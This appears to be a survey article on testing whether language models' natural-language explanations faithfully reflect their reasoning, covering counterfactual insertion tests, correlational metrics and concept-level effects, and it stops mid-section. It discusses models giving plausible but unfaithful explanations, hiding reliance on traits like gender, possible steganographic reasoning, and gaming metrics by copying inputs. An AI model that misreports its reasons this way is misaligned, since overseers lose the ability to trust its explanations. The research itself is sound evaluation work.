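# Measuring the Faithfulness and Self-Consistency of Language Models' Explanations

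## What a faithful explanation is and how behaviour can test it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. When asked why they gave an answer, current models reply fluently with reasons in free text, called a natural language explanation or self-explanation. These explanations are easier for people without technical training to read than the alternatives. One alternative is feature attribution, which gives a numerical score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, which takes a specialist to follow. A readable explanation is attractive in fields like medicine or lending, where someone has to decide whether to act on a model's answer. But the model produces the explanation by the same process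 of predicting text that produced the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the answer.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because a model has no access to the internal process that generates its outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the explanations of 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, often help to predict the models' behaviour. Judging between these views requires some definitions and a way to test faithfulness.

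### Reasons after the answer and before it

A model can explain its answer either after giving it or before. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built both versions from small networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. In predict-and-explain, a network chose a label and then generated an explanation conditioned on it. In explain-then-predict, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Language models now do both through prompting. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, while a chain of thought is reasoning written before the answer, which is then conditioned on it. For example, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive, and the model writes out that 3 + 2 = 5 before it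 answers 5.

In the original form of explain-then-predict, used by Camburu and colleagues, the second network saw only the explanation. In the modern form, a language model that has finished its chain of thought still has the question in its input, so it may answer from the question alone without using the reasoning. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it names the factors that determined the answer. It has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the reasoning text that came before it. A post-hoc explanation can only have the explanatory kind, since the model has already answered when it starts to explain.

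A chain of thought can also list the right factors without affecting the answer. A capable model may not need to write anything down to solve an easy problem, so deleting the text might change nothing. Conversely, an answer may depend heavily on written steps whose words no longer mean what a human reader takes them to mean. Siegel and colleagues mention that this could happen through gradual drift in meaning or through steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text.

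### Why a convincing explanation may not be a faithful one

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. An explanation can have either without the other. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

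Human ratings do not measure whether an explanation is faithful, because the raters do not know how the model reached its answer. If they did, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, nobody would need the explanation. Raters can only report how convincing they find it. Comparison with human-written explanations does not work either, because those give reasons why the right answer is right, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe a bad reason. Suppose a model labels a film review as negative because the word "war" appears in it. An explanation that cited the word would be faithful, but most raters would mark it down.

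Measuring whether explanations help people at their work does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" a model by highlighting random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their decisions improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

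Researchers normally lack a ground truth, an independent record of the model's reasons to compare with the explanation. They can inspect every weight of an open model, but Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that nobody knows how 7 billion parameters interact to produce one prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still gave the absence of an observable ground truth as the reason it is unclear what current metrics measure.

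Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose evaluating how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### The common recipe

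Since the reasons themselves are out of reach, researchers test what ought to follow from them. Most tests change the model's input and look at what happens to its answer. In full, the recipe runs as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester prepares a related input, often a counterfactual input, meaning a changed version of the original question.
3. The model answers the related input.
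4. A rule decides whether the second answer fits the explanation of the first.

In an invented example, a bank gives a model the file of a loan applicant who earns 24,000 a year, and the model refuses the loan "because income is too low". A tester raises the income to 60,000, changes nothing else in the file and asks again. If low income was the reason, the model should now approve the loan. The tester then restores the original income and changes only the postcode. The explanation did not mention the postcode, so the model should still refuse.

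| Answer after raising the income | Answer after changing the postcode | Reading of "because income is too low" |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Refuse | Both answers fit |
| Approve | Approve | Income mattered, but the explanation omits the postcode |
| Refuse | Approve | No sign that income mattered, and the explanation omits the postcode |
| Refuse | Refuse | No sign that income mattered, and the real reason is still unknown |

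The last row needs some care. Suppose the model refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 and, separately, anyone from the applicant's original postcode. Changing only the income or only the postcode then leaves the refusal in place, so the tester sees no effect of either, although both matter. The model approves the loan only when the tester changes both at once. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests that remove parts of the input rely on a "linearity assumption", which is that the parts contribute independently to the decision. They do not endorse this assumption, and it is false for this loan file.

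The wording of an explanation also limits what a test can establish. "Too low" gives no threshold, so a refusal at 26,000 would not contradict the explanation. The tester has to pick a raise large enough that the explanation implies approval on any sensible reading.

Jacovi and Goldberg's "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, removing a comma can change its answer, and asking for an explanation can lower its accuracy. They conclude that existing tests of this kind do not suit self-explanations.

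That seems too strong for at least some of these problems. A tester can run each version of the loan file many times, keep the request for an explanation the same, and compare the effect of changing the postcode with that of a trivial edit, such as removing a comma. If the new postcode raises approvals from 5% of runs to 80% and removing the comma changes nothing, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Repetition does not help with the two overlapping rules, or with another of their objections, that an altered input may be unnatural enough to cause behaviour the model would not show on an ordinary one.

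A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. One clear, repeatable mismatch shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but a pass covers only the changes the tester thought to make. An untested detail, such as the applicant's age or surname, might still have mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg note that proving an explanation faithful could require checking the entire input space.

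Siegel and colleagues still use the word "faithfulness" for what such tests measure, because they think the tests reveal something about the process inside the model. If a new postcode changes the answer, the tester has learned that the model's process depends on the postcode in that context, and can check whether the explanation reflects this. Parcalabescu and Frank prefer "self-consistency", meaning agreement among a model's own outputs, because the tests never examine the internal process. They hold that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

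### Consistency between answers, and between words and answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give self-consistency a general form. They propose it mainly as something to train models towards, but it describes tests equally well. For two related inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big].$$

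Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability distribution over outputs of a model with parameters $\theta$ given input $x$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are outputs drawn from it. The consistency function $\phi$ takes both inputs and both outputs and returns a higher number the better they fit together. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the outputs the model might produce, so the definition allows for a model that answers differently from run to run. The definition extends to any number of inputs.

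One simple choice of $\phi$ is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\big] - 1,$$

where $R$ is a relation between the inputs and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The bracketed term equals 1 if "when $R$ holds, $S$ holds" is true of the pair and 0 if it is false. A consistent pair therefore scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. For the bank, $R$ could be "the two files differ only in postcode" and $S$ "the two decisions are the same". A refusal for one postcode and an approval for the other would score −1.

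That check compares answers with each other and doesn't use an explanation. Pres and colleagues call this instance-level consistency. At the meta-level, $\phi$ also takes the model's description of its own behaviour as input and scores whether it matches what the model does. In their version for a chain of thought, the tester builds a changed prompt from the factors that the reasoning presented as decisive, and $\phi$ is 0 if the reasoning accounts for the difference between the two cases and −1 if it does not.

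A model can fail the instance-level check and pass the meta-level one, or the reverse. A bank's model that refuses applicants from one postcode and approves identical applicants from the next is inconsistent at the instance level. If it explains a refusal with "because of the postcode", the explanation is accurate even though the lending is discriminatory. If a model ignores postcodes but cites the postcode as the reason for a refusal, its decisions are consistent across postcodes but its explanation is false. Tests of explanations therefore need the meta-level comparison, or at least some step that connects the explanation to the answers.

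The formula does not specify how to decide whether a sentence "explains" a pair of answers, so a person or program has to judge. Searching for the word "postcode" is easy but will miss "the area where the applicant lives". A human reader or a second language model will catch the paraphrase but make errors of their own.

"Self-consistency" has another, quite separate meaning in work on language models. In the decoding method of Wang and colleagues, the model answers one question many times, each time with a freshly sampled chain of thought, and the most frequent final answer wins. If $a_i$ is the answer at the end of the $i$-th of $m$ samples, the method returns

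$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The vote is meant to improve answers. It compares answers to a single unchanged question and discards the reasoning that led to them, so if a model refused the same loan in all 40 samples, the vote would be unanimous whatever the model's reason was.

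### The recurring datasets

Much of the research uses the same few datasets. One is e-SNLI, for which Camburu and colleagues added human explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence in which the adult walks away empty-handed, and the human explanation is that holding a stick involves the hands.

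*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents ComVE, a dataset of 11,997 items. Each item pairs two similar statements, such as John putting a turkey into a fridge and John putting an elephant into it, and the task is to identify the one that defies common sense. Human-written reasons accompany the nonsensical statement. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) presents ECQA, which covers 10,962 common-sense questions with five options each. One question is about where a frisbee is likely to be while in play. The explanations average about 50 words because they justify the right option (here, the air) and refute the wrong ones (such as a roof or a tree).

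*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva et al., 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions, each of which takes several reasoning steps that the question doesn't state. To answer whether a monocle would be appropriate for a cyclops, for example, the solver has to know that a cyclops has one eye. Each question comes with a breakdown into steps and supporting paragraphs from Wikipedia. Humans answered 87% correctly.

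The human explanations in these datasets can be used to judge whether a model's explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, because the model may have relied on a different valid reason, as Siegel and colleagues note, or on a spurious pattern in the data. For example, Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work on the Stanford corpus in which a network given only the second sentence of each pair chose the right label 67% of the time, helped by words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which appear mostly in contradictions. A model that had learned this shortcut could still write a sensible explanation about sticks and hands.

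## Inserting words and checking whether the explanation mentions them

A tester can change the postcode in one loan file by hand. Testing thousands of explanations takes a change that a program can make to any question and a check that it can run on any explanation. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, proposed inserting words. Their Counterfactual Test has four steps:

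1. The model answers a question.
2. A program inserts a word or short phrase into the question.
3. The model answers the new version and explains its new answer.
4. If the answer has changed, the program searches the new explanation for the inserted text. An explanation without it counts as unfaithful.

If the answer stays the same, the program sets the case aside.

In one e-SNLI case, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral", because not all men are tall. The program then changes the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", and the model switches to "contradiction". The switch is sensible because the suit is black, but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person". Since "blue" is the only word added, it must have contributed to the new answer, yet the explanation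 doesn't mention it.

This test checks the explanation the model gives for its answer to the altered question. It does not use the explanation of the first answer, unlike the loan example, where the tester used new answers to check the explanation of the first decision.

### The results of 2023

Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on T5-base, a small Google language model that they trained to answer and explain. They used e-SNLI, ComVE and CoS-E. CoS-E is a set of common-sense questions with shorter explanations than those in ECQA. They looked for insertions in two ways. The simpler was to put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, trying four words at each of four places. The other was to train a second T5-base as an editor. In training, they blanked out one to three consecutive tokens of a question, gave the editor the model's answer and had it fill the gap.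 At test time, they gave it a different answer so that it would propose words to suit that answer.

The table combines results from both search methods. The ranges cover four versions of the model, which differed in whether one network produced both the answer and the explanation or two networks split these tasks, and in whether the explaining network received the answer first.

| Dataset | Questions where some insertion flipped the answer | Share of those with an unmentioned insertion | Share of all questions |
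|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

T5-base is tiny by current standards, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Atanasova and colleagues stress that the figures do not estimate how often the explanations were unfaithful. A question counts against the model if the search finds even one unmentioned insertion that changes the answer, so trying more words could raise the figures. None of the four versions was consistently the most faithful, not even the version in which one network wrote the explanation before another chose the answer. Random words went unmentioned more often than the editor's words in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, perhaps because random words are rarer in the training data.

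An explanation that leaves out the inserted word may still be faithful, because the word might have shifted the model's focus to another part of the question. If inserting "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", an explanation about height would describe the immediate reason for the answer. Atanasova and colleagues presume that the explanation should still mention the insertion, because adding it changed the answer. They expect such shifts to be rare but did not test this.

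Explaining an answer also differs from explaining why the answer changed. The model explaining the blue suit is not comparing it with the version without "blue", so it has no particular reason to single that word out. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an explanation may omit the insertion and still report other factors that contributed to the answer. Failing the test therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete, but does not always show that the factors it mentions are false.

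### Copying the question earns a perfect score

A model could pass the Counterfactual Test every time by repeating the question word for word as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues observed in 2024 that the rate of unfaithfulness would then be 0%, because the copy always contains the inserted text. But the copy doesn't show which words mattered. A useful explanation has to leave out words that made no difference, and the test can't check for this because it sets aside every insertion that had no effect.

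A longer explanation is more likely to contain the inserted word, so length can distort the results even if a model doesn't copy the whole question. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025), four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrote their explanations up to three times in response to feedback. The Counterfactual Test was the only measure of faithfulness. With the best kind of feedback, a list of the five input words with the highest attribution scores, average unfaithfulness fell from 54.81% to 36.02%, but the explanations also grew longer with each round.

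Length cannot account for all of the reduction in unfaithfulness, because general written criticism lengthened the explanations more than the word lists did but reduced unfaithfulness less. The rewritten explanations may have mentioned more of the words that mattered, or they may have mentioned more of the input's words regardless of whether they mattered. A word list can cover much of a short input. One ComVE item consists of "He ate an interesting book" and "He read an interesting book", so a list of five words covers half of it. To tell which explanation is right, a tester would have to count mentions of insertions that did not change the answer.

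### Comparing mention with impact

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues introduced the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which measures whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words have a larger impact. They also wanted a finer measure of impact. In the original counterfactual test, an insertion that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% can count as a flip, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not count.

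Their measure is the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers $y$. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves from some answers to others. In one e-SNLI case, three people ride a carriage pulled by four horses, and the second sentence is "The horses are scrawny." Llama-2-70B, a Meta model, gives 75.0% to neutral and 23.6% to contradiction. When the horses become "joyous", neutral drops to 4.9% and contradiction rises to 94.4%. Entailment stays at 0.1%, so $T$ is half of 70.1 plus 70.8 percentage points, or about 0.70. The new explanation is that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny, which counts as a mention.

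For insertion $i$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. CCT is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between mention and impact:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)(T_i - \bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2}}.$$

Bars denote averages over all insertions. The score lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that mentions have no linear relationship to impact. Because $M$ takes only two values, the formula can also be written as

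$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\bar T_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar T_{\text{unmentioned}}}{\text{SD}(T)}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the share of insertions that the explanations mention and SD is the standard deviation. The numerator is the average impact of the mentioned words minus that of the unmentioned ones, so mentioning everything indiscriminately does not help.

The two tests can rank datasets differently. These are the results for Llama-2-70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

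| Dataset | Unfaithfulness on the Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the Counterfactual Test and worst on CCT. The prompt included examples of ECQA's long human explanations, and the model imitated them by repeating much of each question. It therefore mentioned most inserted words whether or not they had any effect.

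CCT needs the model's answer probabilities, which companies do not always provide for their models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore proposed a simpler version, phi-CCT. It replaces $T_i$ with $I_i$, which is 1 if the insertion flips the model's top answer and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \text{corr}(M, I).$$

The name comes from the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In this notation, the Counterfactual Test score is $\sum_i M_i I_i / \sum_i I_i$, the share of answer-flipping words that the explanations mention.

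Replacing the probabilities loses little information. Across combinations of dataset, model and prompt, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, while the Counterfactual Test accounted for 9%. Most insertions barely change the probabilities, so there are few cases of intermediate impact for CCT to capture. The probabilities are still useful for inspecting a single case, since they show whether the model's decision was close.

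### Why longer explanations can score both better and worse

Correlation removes the reward for copying, but explanation length still matters. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions, 50 of which flip the answer, and runs the same model twice, asking first for long explanations and then for short ones.

| | Long explanations | Short explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned, of the 50 words that flipped the answer | 40 | 20 |
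| Mentioned, of the 950 that did not | 380 | 38 |
| Counterfactual Test score | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| phi-CCT | 0.18 | 0.34 |

The Counterfactual Test uses only the first row, so the long explanations score twice as high. For phi-CCT, the long explanations give

$$\frac{40 \times 570 - 380 \times 10}{\sqrt{420 \times 580 \times 50 \times 950}} \approx 0.18.$$

Of the inserted words that the long explanations didn't mention, 570 left the answer unchanged and 10 flipped it. The four terms under the root are the total numbers of words that were mentioned, were not mentioned, flipped the answer, and did not flip it. The same calculation for the short explanations gives 0.34.

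The order reverses because inserted words rarely flip the answer. The long explanations mention 20 more of the words that flipped it than the short explanations do, but also 342 more of the words that did not. Of the inserted words mentioned in long explanations, 10% flipped the answer (40 of 420), compared with 34% for short explanations (20 of 58).

Siegel and colleagues give the general relationship in their 2025 paper. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of answer-flipping words that explanations mention, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of the other words that they mention. If $k$ is the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips, then

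$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,\big(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR}\big)}}.$$

In the example, the long explanations have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40, and the short ones have a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.04. If half of all insertions flipped the answer and these rates stayed the same, phi-CCT would be nearly equal, at 0.41 for the long explanations and 0.43 for the short. If 70% did, the long explanations would score higher, at 0.39 compared with 0.36.

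So explanations that mention inserted words at the same rates can get quite different scores, depending on how often the tester's insertions flip the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) built a training reward from phi-CCT and balanced the data so that half of the insertions flipped the answer. Its phi-CCT scores are not comparable with those from unbalanced data. In the example, balancing alone would more than double the score of the long explanations.

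For Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B, only 1.4% of insertions into ComVE items flipped the answer. At that rate, explanations that mentioned every influential word and only a tenth of the others would score just 0.33.

F-AUROC, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids this dependence. The name stands for faithfulness measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard way of judging classifiers. The tester asks the model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots each setting as a point with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary that runs from (0, 0), which represents never mentioning an inserted word, through the best of these points to (1, 1), which represents always mentioning it. The score ranges from 0.5, when mentions are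 unrelated to flips, to 1.

In the example the boundary runs from (0, 0) through (0.04, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.80) to (1, 1). The area under its three segments is

$$0.008 + 0.216 + 0.540 = 0.764,$$

so F-AUROC is about 0.76. On their own, the short explanations would give 0.68 and the long ones 0.70. By this measure the two settings are about equally informative, and what separates them is mostly how much they mention.

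That makes F-AUROC better for comparing models whose explanations tend to differ in length. It is less informative about any one explanation, because a user reads a single explanation at a single length. Someone deciding how seriously to take a mentioned word would want to know whether the chance that it mattered is 10% or 34%, which F-AUROC doesn't show. But those chances wouldn't carry over to ordinary questions, because flips are rare mainly due to the tester's choice of words.

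### Which scores a model can get without any information

Siegel and colleagues had claimed in 2024 that a model cannot trivially game CCT. Their 2025 paper gives this claim a precise form. A metric is $\alpha$-gameable on a dataset if some model can achieve an expected score of at least $\alpha$, in the limit of unlimited data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of the insertions' impact. Independence means that knowing whether an explanation mentions a word gives no clue about whether the word mattered. The paper proves four results:

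- The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable on every dataset. A model that picks its answers at random and copies the question as its explanation gets the maximum score.
- CCT is at most 0-gameable. If mention and impact are independent, their covariance is zero, and so is the correlation that the score approaches as the data grow.
- phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable, by the same argument.
- F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable. Independence makes TPR and FPR converge to the same value, so every point approaches the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, the lowest score possible.

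If a model always copies the question into its explanation, it mentions every inserted word. Because the mentions never vary, the formula in the correlational tests divides zero by zero. Cheah and colleagues treat the result as a correlation of zero, which fits the purpose of the test.

The theorems cover only explanations that carry no information about impact, so they do not show that a high score requires a good explanation. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model trained on these metrics could learn to write explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs, or that are just lists of words. A list of exactly the inserted words that flipped the answer would get a perfect phi-CCT, even if it left out nouns, numbers and anything else in the question that influenced the answer.

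A correlation also does not show that the model drew on knowledge of its own workings. A striking word may both change the answer and be an obvious thing to mention. If so, a separate program that mentioned every striking word would score above zero without any access to the model.

### The study of 75 models

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues applied all these metrics to 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 34 were pretrained models, which continue a text, and 41 were instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Most were open models such as Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, but the study also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Gemini. The newest models date from early 2025, so the study does not cover current frontier models.

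The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into examples from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. To filter out unnatural insertions, they showed Qwen 2.5 72B each sentence before and after the change, asked whether it still made sense with the new word added, and ranked the insertions by the probability of "Yes". The top 20% still included many very odd sentences, so they kept only the top 5% and tested 20,000 of these per dataset. The models always chose the most probable next token, so that random variation between runs wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the inserted word.

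In two e-SNLI examples from Qwen 2.5 72B, one explanation passes the test and the other fails. In the first example, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behaviour and asks them to be quiet. The second sentence says she is trying to let the class enjoy a field trip, and the model assigns 100% to neutral. With "exultantly" inserted before "enjoy", the model assigns 97.2% to contradiction. It explains that being told to be quiet contradicts "the idea of them exultantly enjoying the field trip". The insertion has an impact of 0.97 and the explanation mentions the inserted word, so it passes.

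In the other case, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the model has to judge whether the man is outdoors. It assigns 99.8% probability to neutral, with the explanation that he could be sweeping inside. Inserting "greyish" to describe the building raises the probability of entailment to 93.8%, and the new explanation is that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors. The impact is 0.94, but the explanation does not mention "greyish". The sweeping alone cannot account for the new answer, because the man was also sweeping the ground in the original version, where the model's answer was neutral.

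Within each family, larger models were more faithful as measured by F-AUROC. All the metrics rose with task accuracy, F-AUROC most consistently. At the same rate of mentioning words that didn't matter, the larger Qwen 2.5 models mentioned more of the words that did, so their advantage did not come only from writing longer explanations. Instruction tuning did not improve faithfulness as clearly. It let researchers control the length of explanations, but many of the differences between tuned and pretrained models of the same size came from how much they wrote.

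Other tests have not always shown larger models to be more faithful. Siegel and colleagues also suggest that the larger models in their own study may have explained their answers faithfully without examining how they reached them. On common-sense questions, the most accurate way to reach an answer may also be the one that people find most plausible. A capable model trained to write plausible explanations would then describe its own process correctly.

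Their ten printed examples, chosen at random from e-SNLI insertions that flipped an answer across the models, lend this some support. In nine of them, the new word adds a detail to the second sentence that the first does not support, such as "heartwarming" before "music". The answer changes to neutral, and the explanation mentions that the detail does not follow. A competent reader would probably say the same without knowing anything about the model. In the tenth, "bewildered" is added to the first sentence, which describes people sitting at tables. The model's answer on whether they are at a wedding reception changes from entailment to contradiction, but the explanation does not mention that they are bewildered. "Greyish" was also added to the first sentence and had no obvious bearing on the question. Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that models mention an inserted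 word when its relevance would be clear to anyone. Siegel and colleagues propose testing this with questions that have several plausible routes to an answer and insertions that affect only some of them.

### What counts as a mention

Atanasova and colleagues' Counterfactual Test defines an explanation as unfaithful if it does not refer to the inserted text, even in different words. In practice, a program searches for the inserted word itself. Siegel and colleagues also accept words with the same stem, so if the inserted word is "calmly", an explanation that the text does not specify whether some children are "calm" counts as mentioning it.

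Such a search still misses paraphrases, as with the postcode. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, inserting "secretly" into a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report changes a model's answer. A search for "secretly" would miss an explanation in which Jordan hid the work. In 2023 one researcher read 800 explanations for Atanasova and colleagues and found no such paraphrases. But those explanations came from T5-base, and a modern chat model can word the same idea in many more ways.

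The search can also credit explanations that don't deserve it. An explanation that calls the inserted word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it, and so does one that contains the word but makes no sense. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged whether a blond man playing a guitar could be a bald man playing a guitar. It first answered "contradiction", saying that playing a guitar requires hair. With "deftly" inserted, it switched to "neutral" and explained that playing a guitar does not imply being bald or playing deftly. This counts as a successful mention, even though the model overlooked that a blond man has hair.

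In the correlational tests, repeating an inserted word that barely affected the model's prediction lowers the score, even if the explanation attaches no importance to the word. Adding "corroded" to describe a fence that two people were walking past hardly changed one model's probabilities, but the model's long explanation restated the scene, including the corroded fence. A human reader would not take this as a claim that the corrosion mattered. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions by their meaning, but early results suggested that this might introduce other errors, so they kept the word search.

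### Strange insertions and single words

Random insertion produces phrases such as "a semi-formal drummer" and "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", and Herrewijnen and colleagues object to such unnatural input. In ComVE, exactly one statement in each pair is supposed to be nonsense, so a new word that makes both statements nonsensical, or neither, leaves the question with no right answer. Siegel and colleagues reply that they are assessing the explanation, and that a model's reasons matter even when the question is confusing. Instead of inserting random words, Wang and Atanasova had GPT-4o write the insertions, with instructions to keep each sentence natural. They checked the insertions for 150 questions and found no incoherent ones.

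Flips remain rare even when the insertions are worded naturally. Qwen 2.5 72B has a flip rate of 1.4% over 20,000 insertions into ComVE, so its true positive rate on that dataset depends on about 280 cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes a related objection to tests that bias a model's decision and check whether its explanation mentions the bias. Frontier models resist such biases, which leaves little to measure. The paper therefore takes its altered questions from data instead of inventing changes.

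Inserting one word at a time also misses overlapping reasons, as with the two rules for refusing a loan, and measuring impact more finely does not fix this.

Finally, the random method inserts only adjectives and adverbs, most of which nobody would have a reason to hide. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might conceal its reasons mainly when people would disapprove of them, for example when it relies on a person's race or sex. Scores from harmless insertions would then overstate how faithful its explanations are in the cases that matter most.

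## Changing facts in the question and estimating their effects

Explanations usually refer to facts about a case, such as a candidate's age, rather than single words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole facts, which they call concepts. One concept can cover several words. Changing a candidate's gender, for example, requires replacing "man" with "woman" and every "he" with "she".

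In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job: an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. The researchers then swapped only the genders, and the model chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70% of runs. It would have kept favouring the 26-year-old if age and skills had decided the matter. Averaged over the two versions, the model cited skills or personal traits in 84% of its explanations, age in 67%, and gender in none.

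The researchers wrote this question to provoke an unfaithful explanation, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. To measure that, they needed a score they could calculate for many questions.

### Comparing a fact's effect with how often explanations cite it

The causal concept effect (CE) measures how much the model's answers shift when a concept changes. For a concept $C$ with current value $c$ in question $x$, it is

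$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the new value, and $P(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's distribution over answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

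$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the nurse example the only alternative is the swap, so the effect of gender is

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42.$$

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as having influenced the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions:

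$$\text{EE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}} P(C \in E \mid x_{c \to c'}).$$

$\mathbb{C}$ contains the current value and the alternatives, and $C \in E$ means that explanation $E$ credits the concept. Matton and colleagues' main experiments, unlike the Counterfactual Test, used only the explanations of the original question.

Causal concept faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question:

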